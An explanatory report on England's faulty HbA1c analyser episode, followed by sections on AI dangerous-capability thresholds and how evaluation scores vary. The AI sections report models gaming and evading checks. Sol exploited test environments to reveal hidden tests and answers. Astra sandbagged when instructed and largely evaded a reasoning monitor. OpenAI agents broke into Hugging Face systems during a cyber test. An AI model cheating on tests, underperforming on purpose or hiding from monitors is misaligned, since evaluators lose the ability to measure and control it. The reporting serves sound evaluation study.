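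England nominally met the conditions WHO had set in 2011 for diagnosing diabetes from HbA1c. Laboratories took part in external quality assessment and reported HbA1c in mmol/mol, the unit of the international reference method. A result of 48 mmol/mol (6.5%) or more is in the diabetic range, and 42 to 47 mmol/mol (6.0 to 6.4%) means "non-diabetic hyperglycaemia", usually called pre-diabetes.

### From the first reports to a national recall

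The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, received the first report of a positive bias in April 2024, according to *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), a safety notice the agency published 15 months later. Freeman (2026), a veterinary pathologist, says in the essay *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* that laboratories' quality control and external quality assessment had revealed an "intermittent issue" by mid-April and again by mid-July.

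In September 2024 the National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs Luton and Dunstable Hospital, in Bedfordshire, announced that 11,000 patients needed retests. Trinity Biotech then sent its customers three safety notices, dated 30 September, 7 October and 25 October. In the first, the company mentioned eight complaints and said it did not expect serious harm, because HbA1c is not the only test doctors use to monitor glucose. In November the company issued a new calibrator, the material with a known HbA1c value that sets the analyser's scale.

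HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported in *1500 patients may need retest over potential results error* that seven laboratories had complained by late November. The Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells trust had identified about 1,500 patients for retests. At least four other trusts had decided that none of their patients needed one.

Two of those four later changed their position. South Tees had told HSJ that its quality control made retests unnecessary, but South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Important information HbA1c blood test accuracy* says that results from 1 July to 22 November 2024 may have been slightly too high and that the trust is contacting patients. The trust says it did not learn of the issue until April 2025, although its own hospital was on the list of complainants the previous November. Perhaps the laboratory knew and the trust's managers did not. The Norfolk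 and Norwich trust had seen no clinically significant changes in its results in 2024, but NNUH's *Important Information* describes plans to call patients back, following new national guidance.

In early spring 2025 the Luton hospital asked Getting It Right First Time, an NHS England programme that reviews clinical services, to examine the evidence. After a rapid review, the programme concluded that the fault lay in the method and not in one laboratory. The MHRA published its notice on 22 July, warning that some laboratories might still be producing biased results. It advised doctors to consider retesting people diagnosed with diabetes or pre-diabetes in or after April 2024.

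NHS England confirmed that 16 trusts used the analyser but declined to name them all. HSJ (2025) worked out the list from laboratories' accreditation certificates and published it on 23 September.

### How the bias came to light

The MHRA's notice says the agency received evidence that results differed between analysers, laboratories had trouble with calibration, results on external quality assessment samples were too high, and patients' results had changed over time. At Luton, both laboratory staff and doctors treating patients raised concerns.

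External quality assessment should have exposed a bias shared by every Hb9210. But Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), an account by NHS and quality-assessment specialists, says that some laboratories compared their results with the average for the same method, which hides a shared bias, instead of with a value traceable to the international reference. If a survey sample has a true value of 48 mmol/mol and every Hb9210 reports about 51, a laboratory that reports 51 matches the average for its method even though its result is 3 mmol/mol too high.

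The specialists think laboratories would have found the bias months earlier if they had tracked the average of their own patients' results, but very few did. The method is cheap and can detect small biases. If patients' results have a standard deviation of 12 mmol/mol (an assumed figure), the average of 600 results has a standard error of 12/√600, or about 0.5. A bias of 2 mmol/mol is too small to notice in one patient's result, but it shifts that average by about four standard errors. A change in which patients doctors are testing can also shift the average, so the laboratory has to rule that out.

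A later analysis of NHS records found a similar pattern nationally. According to Freeman, diagnoses of diabetes and pre-diabetes spiked around July and August 2024 in trusts whose laboratories used the Trinity Biotech assay, but not in those that used its main competitor, made by Tosoh.

Certification could not have caught a problem that developed later. Rohlfing (2026) explains in *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* that the American NGSP certifies a method at the manufacturer's site, using one instrument and one lot of reagents and calibrators under optimal conditions. Hospitals run many instruments and receive new lots every few months.

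### The manufacturer's explanation

In its notice of 25 October 2024, which Freeman summarizes, Trinity Biotech blamed a combination of factors, including carryover, in which traces of one blood sample contaminate the next, and its calibrators. Every calibrator lot had met the company's specification, but the values it assigned had tended towards the lower limit in earlier lots and had drifted towards the upper limit in recent ones. The company said that some laboratories might notice the change if their analyser was not in the best condition.

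A specification like this limits how far each lot can be from the target, but it allows a change of up to twice that size between lots. If the limits were 2% either way, a laboratory could switch from a lot near −2% to one near +2%, and all its patients' results would rise by almost 4% without either lot failing. HSJ quotes the company as saying that the system "continues to operate within specification" when laboratories follow the instructions. That could be true even while patients were getting different diagnoses from the same blood.

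Carryover is a less convincing cause of a consistent bias. If traces of one patient's blood simply mix with the next patient's, a high sample raises the next result and a low sample lowers it. That would scatter results and make two analysers disagree, but it would not raise everyone's results.

Calibrators do not explain everything either. South Tees says that the new calibrator solved its problem after 22 November 2024. But at the Barking, Havering and Redbridge trust in east London, the affected periods were January to March 2024 and August 2024 to January 2025, according to *SOP for Primary Care for managing patients affected by potentially unreliable HbA1c* (Akinlade, 2025), the trust's instructions to family doctors. The trouble there began before anyone had reported a bias to the MHRA and continued after the new calibrator arrived. Maintenance may account for some of the difference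 between laboratories. Trinity Biotech agreed to state more clearly in its instructions that the analyser needs servicing every six months or 15,000 samples, whichever comes first.

### How large was the bias?

The MHRA's notice does not give a figure for the size of the bias, and neither do Freeman or the specialists writing for Westgard QC. The Barking trust told doctors that it could not say with confidence what any individual's correct result should have been.

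The trust gave priority for retesting to newly diagnosed people with results between 48 and 55 mmol/mol, because they were the most likely to change category. Someone with a result of 56 would have changed category only if the result was at least 9 mmol/mol too high, so the doctors who set the rule presumably thought such large errors unlikely.

The best evidence about the consequences comes from Luton, where about 75% of the more than 11,000 people invited for a retest had one. In 45% of them, the new result differed from the old one by more than the method's tolerance. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to pre-diabetes for 21% of patients and from pre-diabetes to normal for another 21%. If those percentages refer to everyone retested, about 1,700 people at one hospital lost a diagnosis of diabetes.

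Not all of them were diagnosed because of the analyser's bias. Weeks or months had passed between the tests, and some people had changed their diet or started medication. Even with an unbiased assay, people who are retested because their result was above a cutpoint will tend to have lower results the second time, because random error had pushed some of them over it. The figures in the simulation by Chai and colleagues imply that the share of single results in the diabetic range that come from people whose true value is below it is about 17% with no bias and about 37% with a bias of +2.5%.

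Luton's results also contradict the highest published estimate of the harm, Freeman's figure of 50,000 to 55,000 people wrongly diagnosed with diabetes or pre-diabetes. The BBC and the Westgard QC account both give 55,000 as the number of people recalled for testing, and more than half of those retested at Luton stayed in the same category.

### Ten thousand extra diagnoses

NHS England told the BBC that type 2 diabetes diagnoses rose by 10,000 in 2024, which was 4% more than expected. If the 10,000 are the excess, NHS England had expected about 250,000 diagnoses.

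A national excess of diagnoses could have other causes, such as a campaign to test more people. The National Diabetes Audit, which collects data on diabetes care in England, designed an analysis that can separate such causes from the effect of the analyser. It counts new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes and pre-diabetes in each month from January 2024 to March 2025 and compares them with the same month a year earlier. It does this separately for general practices that sent blood samples to an affected laboratory and for a control group of other practices, nationally and by local health area.

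Suppose the practices using affected laboratories went from 100 diagnoses in August 2023 to 130 in August 2024, while the control practices went from 100 to 105. Based on the control practices, 5 of the 30 extra diagnoses would probably have happened anyway, and the analyser would account for the other 25. Comparing the same month in both years also removes seasonal effects.

The design probably understates the effect in some places. The baseline for January to March 2025 is January to March 2024, when the Barking laboratory's results were already unreliable. Doctors have also been deleting wrong diagnoses from patients' records, so a count made afterwards could miss some of them. A comparison with the previous year can also detect only a change in bias, so an analyser that had read 3 mmol/mol too high for a decade would produce no excess.

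### Does the simulation predict an effect of this size?

Chai and colleagues simulated retests using the WHO categories, which match the English ones, so we can use their results to check whether a modest bias could produce 10,000 extra diagnoses. The table shows the distribution of single test results, calculated from their error rates and the share of the sample in each category.

| Simulated assay | Normal (below 6.0%) | Pre-diabetes (6.0 to 6.4%) | Diabetes (6.5% or more) |
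|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 77% | 17% | 6.0% |
| No bias, CV 2% | 76% | 18% | 6.5% |
| No bias, CV 3.5% | 74% | 19% | 7.2% |
| Bias +2.5%, CV 2% | 63% | 28% | 9.2% |
| Bias −3%, CV 2% | 86% | 9% | 4.6% |

Making the assay less precise, with a CV of 3.5% instead of 2%, adds less than one percentage point to the diabetic group. The positive bias adds almost three, which increases the group by about 43%. At the cutpoint this bias is 1.8 mmol/mol. (That is 3.7% of 48 and not 2.5%, because the two scales have different zero points.)

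NHS England says fewer than 10% of its laboratories were affected. If they handled a tenth of all tests and the bias lasted the whole year, national diagnoses would rise by a tenth of 43%, or 4.3%. If the bias lasted only from July to November, the rise would be 1.8%. A bias no larger than the ordinary differences between laboratories could therefore produce an effect of the same order as NHS England's 4%.

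The same calculation can estimate the bias from the number of extra diagnoses. If all 10,000 came from a tenth of the laboratories in five months, diagnoses from those laboratories would have had to roughly double. By the density rule, that would take a bias of 0.3 percentage points or slightly more (between 3 and 4 mmol/mol). This estimate is rough because the people English doctors choose to test differ from a sample of the Singaporean public, and some English patients would have needed a second abnormal result before diagnosis.

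Luton's retests suggest a similar total. If 21% of all 55,000 people recalled had lost a diabetes diagnosis, as in Luton, the total would be about 11,500. The agreement may be partly luck, because trusts used different rules for whom to recall and not everyone came for a retest.

The table also suggests that NHS England's figure leaves out most of the people who were given a wrong label. In the simulation, the positive bias adds about ten percentage points to the pre-diabetic group, more than three times what it adds to the diabetic group, because many more people have true values just below 42 mmol/mol than just below 48.

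### Why a second test on the same analyser did not help

English doctors could confirm a high HbA1c result with a second HbA1c test, as WHO's guidance allows. Affected laboratories usually ran the second sample on the same model of analyser while the bias persisted, so a second high result seemed to confirm the first but largely repeated its error.

In August 2025 the Barking trust was still using the Hb9210 and expected to replace it in September or October. Akinlade instructed doctors not to diagnose diabetes from the current HbA1c test alone. For people with a recent diagnosis and no symptoms, Akinlade suggested measuring fasting glucose or waiting for the new analyser.

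Fasting glucose was not necessarily more accurate. In the simulation, a +7% bias in the glucose assay put 36% of people with moderately raised fasting glucose into the diabetic range, compared with 10% without bias. But the Hb9210's error does not affect glucose assays.

The trust also had a regulatory reason. Trinity Biotech's instructions listed the analyser only for monitoring people who already had diabetes. Hospitals had also been using it for diagnosis, and the company agreed to add that use to the instructions. In a letter to doctors, the trust (BHRUT, 2025) said that HbA1c remained suitable for monitoring. That is reasonable if the bias is constant, because it cancels out when a doctor compares two results. But if the bias comes and goes, a patient can seem to have got worse between tests. Akinlade acknowledges that some patients may have had their treatment stepped up for this reason.

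### Harm to patients

Vicky Davies, a 36-year-old from Hull, told the BBC that she was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes in October 2024. Her doctors advised her to lose weight, sent her for eye screening and later prescribed metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, at the maximum dose of four tablets a day. She had stomach problems and dizziness during the four months she took it. In April 2025 a new test showed no diabetes, which she put down to the metformin. Later that month she learned that the original result might have been wrong and that she should stop the drug immediately. Her GP practice said it had not known about the problems at the laboratories.

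NHS England's national clinical director for diabetes, Clare Hambling, said that the clinical risk of harm was low, and NHS England said that patients would first receive lifestyle advice and support. Early figures are consistent with a low risk. By the end of October 2024, the Bedfordshire trust had retested about 7,500 people and identified fewer than five cases of harm, all of which it considered low-level, although its reviews were continuing. The Barking trust reported no patient complaints by August 2025.

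These counts probably miss much of the harm from a wrong diagnosis. Davies described stress and time off work for appointments. Freeman adds higher insurance premiums and, in some cases, restrictions on driving. A trust that looks for clinical harm in medical records will not find most of these effects, and patients who don't yet know that their diagnosis was wrong have no reason to complain.

Akinlade warns of a "high risk of harm" if a doctor correcting the records removes the diagnosis from someone who does have diabetes, because that person would stop receiving care such as eye screening. For each wrong diagnosis, the practice has to delete the diabetes code, add a note explaining the laboratory's error, check that the patient is no longer on the diabetes register, and inform the eye screening service.

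### Changes in 2026

The specialists who wrote the Westgard QC account published ten recommendations in April 2026. NHS England has set up a committee on the quality and safety of diagnostics, and the MHRA is setting up another to monitor how tests perform after they go on sale. The MHRA had previously relied mainly on its Yellow Card scheme, which very few laboratories used to report problems with tests. *The missing piece* traces part of the problem to the period after 1990, when UK quality assessment schemes had to fund themselves and compete for customers (Marrington, Sinclair and MacKenzie, 2026). No single body has a full picture of how British laboratories perform. *Clinical quality in UK laboratory medicine* adds that hospitals and regulators had implemented little of what an earlier official review of diagnostic errors recommended (Marrington, Freedman and colleagues, 2026).

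Two British quality assessment schemes have adopted a 5% limit on total error in HbA1c. At 48 mmol/mol, that is 2.4 mmol/mol, so a laboratory within the limit can still report a true value of 46 as 48. The specialists accept that even good assays vary around what they call the "magic numbers" in national guidance. They have asked the Association for Laboratory Medicine, a professional body, to propose rules for diagnosing diabetes that take measurement uncertainty into account.

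The Hb9210 is still on sale. Trinity Biotech (2026) announced in February that the analyser, with a new column system, was the only one to receive the international chemistry federation's gold classification for that year. Independent US data are also favourable. In the survey that Rohlfing summarized in August, results from 46 laboratories using the Hb9210 were on average between 0.03 and 0.25 percentage points low.

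Several English trusts have nevertheless replaced the Hb9210, but a new analyser has its own bias. One sample in the American survey had a reference value of 6.34%, in the pre-diabetic range. Laboratories using the Hb9210 reported 6.31% on average. The Tosoh G8 is made by the competitor whose English users had seen no spike in diagnoses, but the 205 laboratories using it reported an average of 6.55%, which is in the diabetic range.

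## Dangerous-capability thresholds for AI models and the tests behind them

A doctor who applies the 6.5% HbA1c cutpoint compares two numbers in the same unit, but an AI developer usually has to compare test scores with a written description, because developers define most of their dangerous-capability thresholds in words. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, counted twelve developers whose policies cover accountability but only seven whose policies cover elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance.

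### Thresholds in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk.

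In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human intervention, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give someone with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the person could do with the tools available in 2021.

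The words "many", "hardened" and "meaningful" have no unit of measurement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague", and OpenAI has described that threshold in different ways. The framework's examples of High are models that automate whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. In a later post, OpenAI said that High includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, which a model could do without automating anything.

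One of OpenAI's thresholds does contain a number. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to *Section 2*, notes from the same site, Anthropic has put less emphasis since version 3.0 on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

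Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. The company uses what it calls holistic assessments to decide whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

### What happens when a model crosses one

OpenAI's framework requires it to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High capability threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards would be.

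Crossing a threshold often changes who can use which version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI similarly restricted the most advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, to a group of testers.

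The consequences can also depend on competitors. If another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to reduce its own safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company.

### Numerical cutoffs for individual tests

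OpenAI sets cutoffs, which it calls "indicative thresholds", for individual automated tests. A score above a cutoff suggests that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with all the other evidence and can ask for deeper study. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

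OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives cutoffs for four tests of the High biological threshold.

| Test | Cutoff | Basis for the cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology laboratory problems (322 questions) | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
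| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60 questions) | 80% | The experts' most common answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide what a model knows. The last column therefore counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper bound on the score. On the multiple-choice test, this lifts Astra above the cutoff. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63.3%), ten short of the cutoff, and refused 16. It got 86% of the other 44 right. At that rate it would have answered about 14 of the 16 correctly and scored about 86% overall, so it probably had the knowledge to pass.

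The cutoffs are uncertain too. If the 12 scientists were a random sample of experts, there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile, which would make the cutoff too low. An 80th percentile also measures how well experts do, not how often novices succeed with a model's help. In that respect it is more like the three-standard-deviation rule for HbA1c than a cutoff based on the retinopathy studies.

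Astra passed three of the four cutoffs after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and the company concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be so easy that they don't distinguish between current models, and is considering retiring them. The framework has no rule for how many tests a model must pass.

For the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI used four newer or retained tests of biological design.

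| Test | Cutoff | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which variants of a viral shell assemble well | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

OpenAI set the cutoff for the viral-shell test using guidance from internal and external experts. For the other three, it held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts, and it says these were difficult to set. All four cutoffs are preliminary. Because Astra passed none of them, the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

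A low score can also reflect a problem with the test. OpenAI retired a test in which a model had to find which of five proteins binds to a target, without being told that only one does. Astra scored 0.0% against a cutoff of 30%. Naming one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so the zero presumably reflects how the model answered more than what it knew about proteins. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable whose name included "single_true".

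### Precautionary assignment

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, longer runs or additional training might reveal more ability. A score above the cutoff is therefore evidence that the model has the ability being tested, but a score below the cutoff may only mean that the testers did not find that ability.

Precautionary assignment means treating a model as over a threshold because the tests cannot show that it is under. If the cutoff is 50% and the testers think they could be missing up to 10 percentage points of a model's ability, they can clear only models that score below 40%. This shifts the effective cutpoint as a biased assay does, except that the developer chooses the shift and knows its direction.

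In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them, according to a summary of the company's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Tests can miss much of a model's ability if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The 16-point drop is larger than the 13 points by which Astra missed the cutoff for published protocols. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instructions,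 but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging.

Precaution has drawbacks. OpenAI says Astra's extra safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. Precaution also makes it less urgent to find out what a model can do. OpenAI notes that further laboratory studies with human participants might overturn Astra's High rating in biology, but the model has the High safeguards either way. In cybersecurity, the company already plans as though every new model could reach High. If every model gets High safeguards by default, only the Critical threshold still affects decisions.

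OpenAI was less cautious at that threshold in biology, where it accepted four scores below preliminary cutoffs as enough evidence that Astra had not reached it. The conclusion is defensible, because most of the scores were far below the cutoffs and OpenAI also tested a version of the model that does not refuse. The result for viral shells is weaker evidence, because Astra's score of 0.528 is not far below the 0.600 cutoff and a different panel of experts could easily have chosen 0.5.

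### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was over the threshold, but it tightened its security, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

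OpenAI published that finding 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). The table lists the main evidence from that post and the system card.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in a browser component | OpenAI | 100% |
| A newer version with 20 recently disclosed flaws | OpenAI | Astra also found and used two unknown flaws |
| Attack on a hardened browser | OpenAI's experts | Success in 29 hours, then 12 more hours for the official release |
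| Attack on a hardened operating system | OpenAI's experts | Full control within 12 hours |
| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Irregular, an outside security company | 86 solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence because the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI built the newer version of the benchmark to avoid this problem.

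The attacks on the browser and the operating system are much closer to the wording of the threshold. The experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. In the browser test, Astra first succeeded against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* confirms a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The outside evidence alone would therefore not have put Astra over a threshold that requires success against hardened systems. OpenAI's decision depends mainly on its own experts' tests of one browser and one operating system, and whether that amounts to "many" systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI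 gives no cutoff scores for these cyber tests.

OpenAI's decision to assign Astra the Critical level is more credible because it went against the company's commercial interest, although the commercial harm was limited. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development, partly because other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the decision, and released Astra on 3 September.

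OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical, along with safeguards it had developed over the preceding weeks.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, Anthropic treats the CB-1 threshold as reached and CB-2 as not reached. It had made the same judgements for Claude Mythos 5 in June, but called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

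According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed CB-1, because it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. CB-2 is harder to test directly, because nobody can safely check whether a model's design for a novel weapon works. Anthropic uses substitutes, such as an RNA sequence design task it introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

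Both judgements on Mythos 5 are Anthropic's own. The card's summary cites outside testing by METR in support of a different conclusion.

Anthropic also compares new models with ones it has already assessed. Its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is below CB-2, a model that is no more capable is probably below it too. But any mistake in assessing Mythos 5 would carry over to the later model, and a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in biology.

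Doubt alone was enough to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025, but it was not enough to classify Mythos 5 as having crossed the CB-2 threshold. Similarly, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology despite doubt, but did not treat it as Critical. One reason may be that crossing a higher threshold has more serious consequences for the developer. A developer that treated every unclear case as having crossed the threshold could be unable to release its best model.

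The thresholds also change. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and version 3.3, effective 26 May, revised the threshold for novel weapons. Mythos 5 came out the following month. Some of the difference between the judgement about Mythos 5 and earlier ones may therefore reflect the new wording rather than the model, much as some people were newly classed as diabetic in 1997 because the American Diabetes Association lowered its cutpoint for fasting glucose.

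### Who brings in outside evaluators

OpenAI's framework lets the company decide when a model needs independent testing, and promises such testing only "when available and feasible". Anthropic's policy sets rules for external review, including how reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what their reviews cover. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the April update an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

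The companies have since promised more access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Governments are adding evaluators whom the developers do not choose. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In the United States, Illinois has an audit law and California has a registry of auditors. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, but its Preparedness Framework still defines the thresholds.

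An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own policy does not necessarily run any tests. A government institute or an embedded evaluator may well run tests, with different tools and more or less time than the developer had, and may get a different score for the same model.

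## One AI model, different scores: what changes with the evaluator and the method

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does software work. All three came from the same set of test runs and differed only in how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated, yet the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

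METR measures models by their time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need much less time or much more. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that the horizon does not measure how long an AI can work independently.

For each model METR uses a suite of 228 tasks, and the model typically attempts each one eight times. Every attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

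$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

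| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a hypothetical 40-hour cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Above |

No developer is known to use a 40-hour cutoff. If one did, whether Sol fell above or below it would depend on METR's scoring rule. The result would still be uncertain, because the interval for the lowest estimate reaches 40 hours and the interval for the middle estimate starts far below it.

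Each rule has a flaw. Counting a cheating run as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a long piece of engineering when it only found a hole in the test. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It also pushes the estimate up if a model cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail, because most of the dropped runs would have been failures.

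A shallow curve can turn a much smaller difference in success rate into a 24-fold difference in horizon. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours and completes 80% of tasks that take a little over an hour, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. With that slope, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate only from 50% to 40%. A model that passed 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50% would therefore have a horizon of nearly 24 hours. If Sol's curve had the same slope, passing 87% of 11.3-hour tasks would be enough for a horizon of 270 hours. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so METR has no data near 270 hours.

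METR said none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared from its own tests. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

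The scoring rule also changes how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A score of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also measured cheating by Sol. It gave five models hacking tasks in which they had to find a hidden string. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and the earlier GPT-5.4 in 14.1% (67 of 475). So Sol had the highest rate of any public model in METR's tests but not in AISI's. With about 475 runs per model, each rate has a standard error of around 1.5 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two models. AISI's tasks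 also differed from METR's, and METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats.

AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. Similarly, any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as honest success, which would make even the 11.3-hour time-horizon estimate too high.

### One set of runs, several curves

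Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized high values of *β*, which made every curve shallower than the data justified. In a post later that month, METR (2026) explained that removing the penalty had reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, even though no models had been retested.

The mistake tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated the progress between them. This bias was not constant, unlike that of an HbA1c assay that always reads 0.3 points high.

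The same post reports results from other reasonable ways to analyse the data. The largest effects were on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
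| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5.3 hours |

Counterintuitively, improving the model's record on short tasks lowers its horizon at 50% success. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure can accommodate those failures only with a shallow curve. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% sooner. The same change nearly doubles the horizon at 80% success, to over two hours, so the model's result would rise relative to a cutoff set at 80% reliability.

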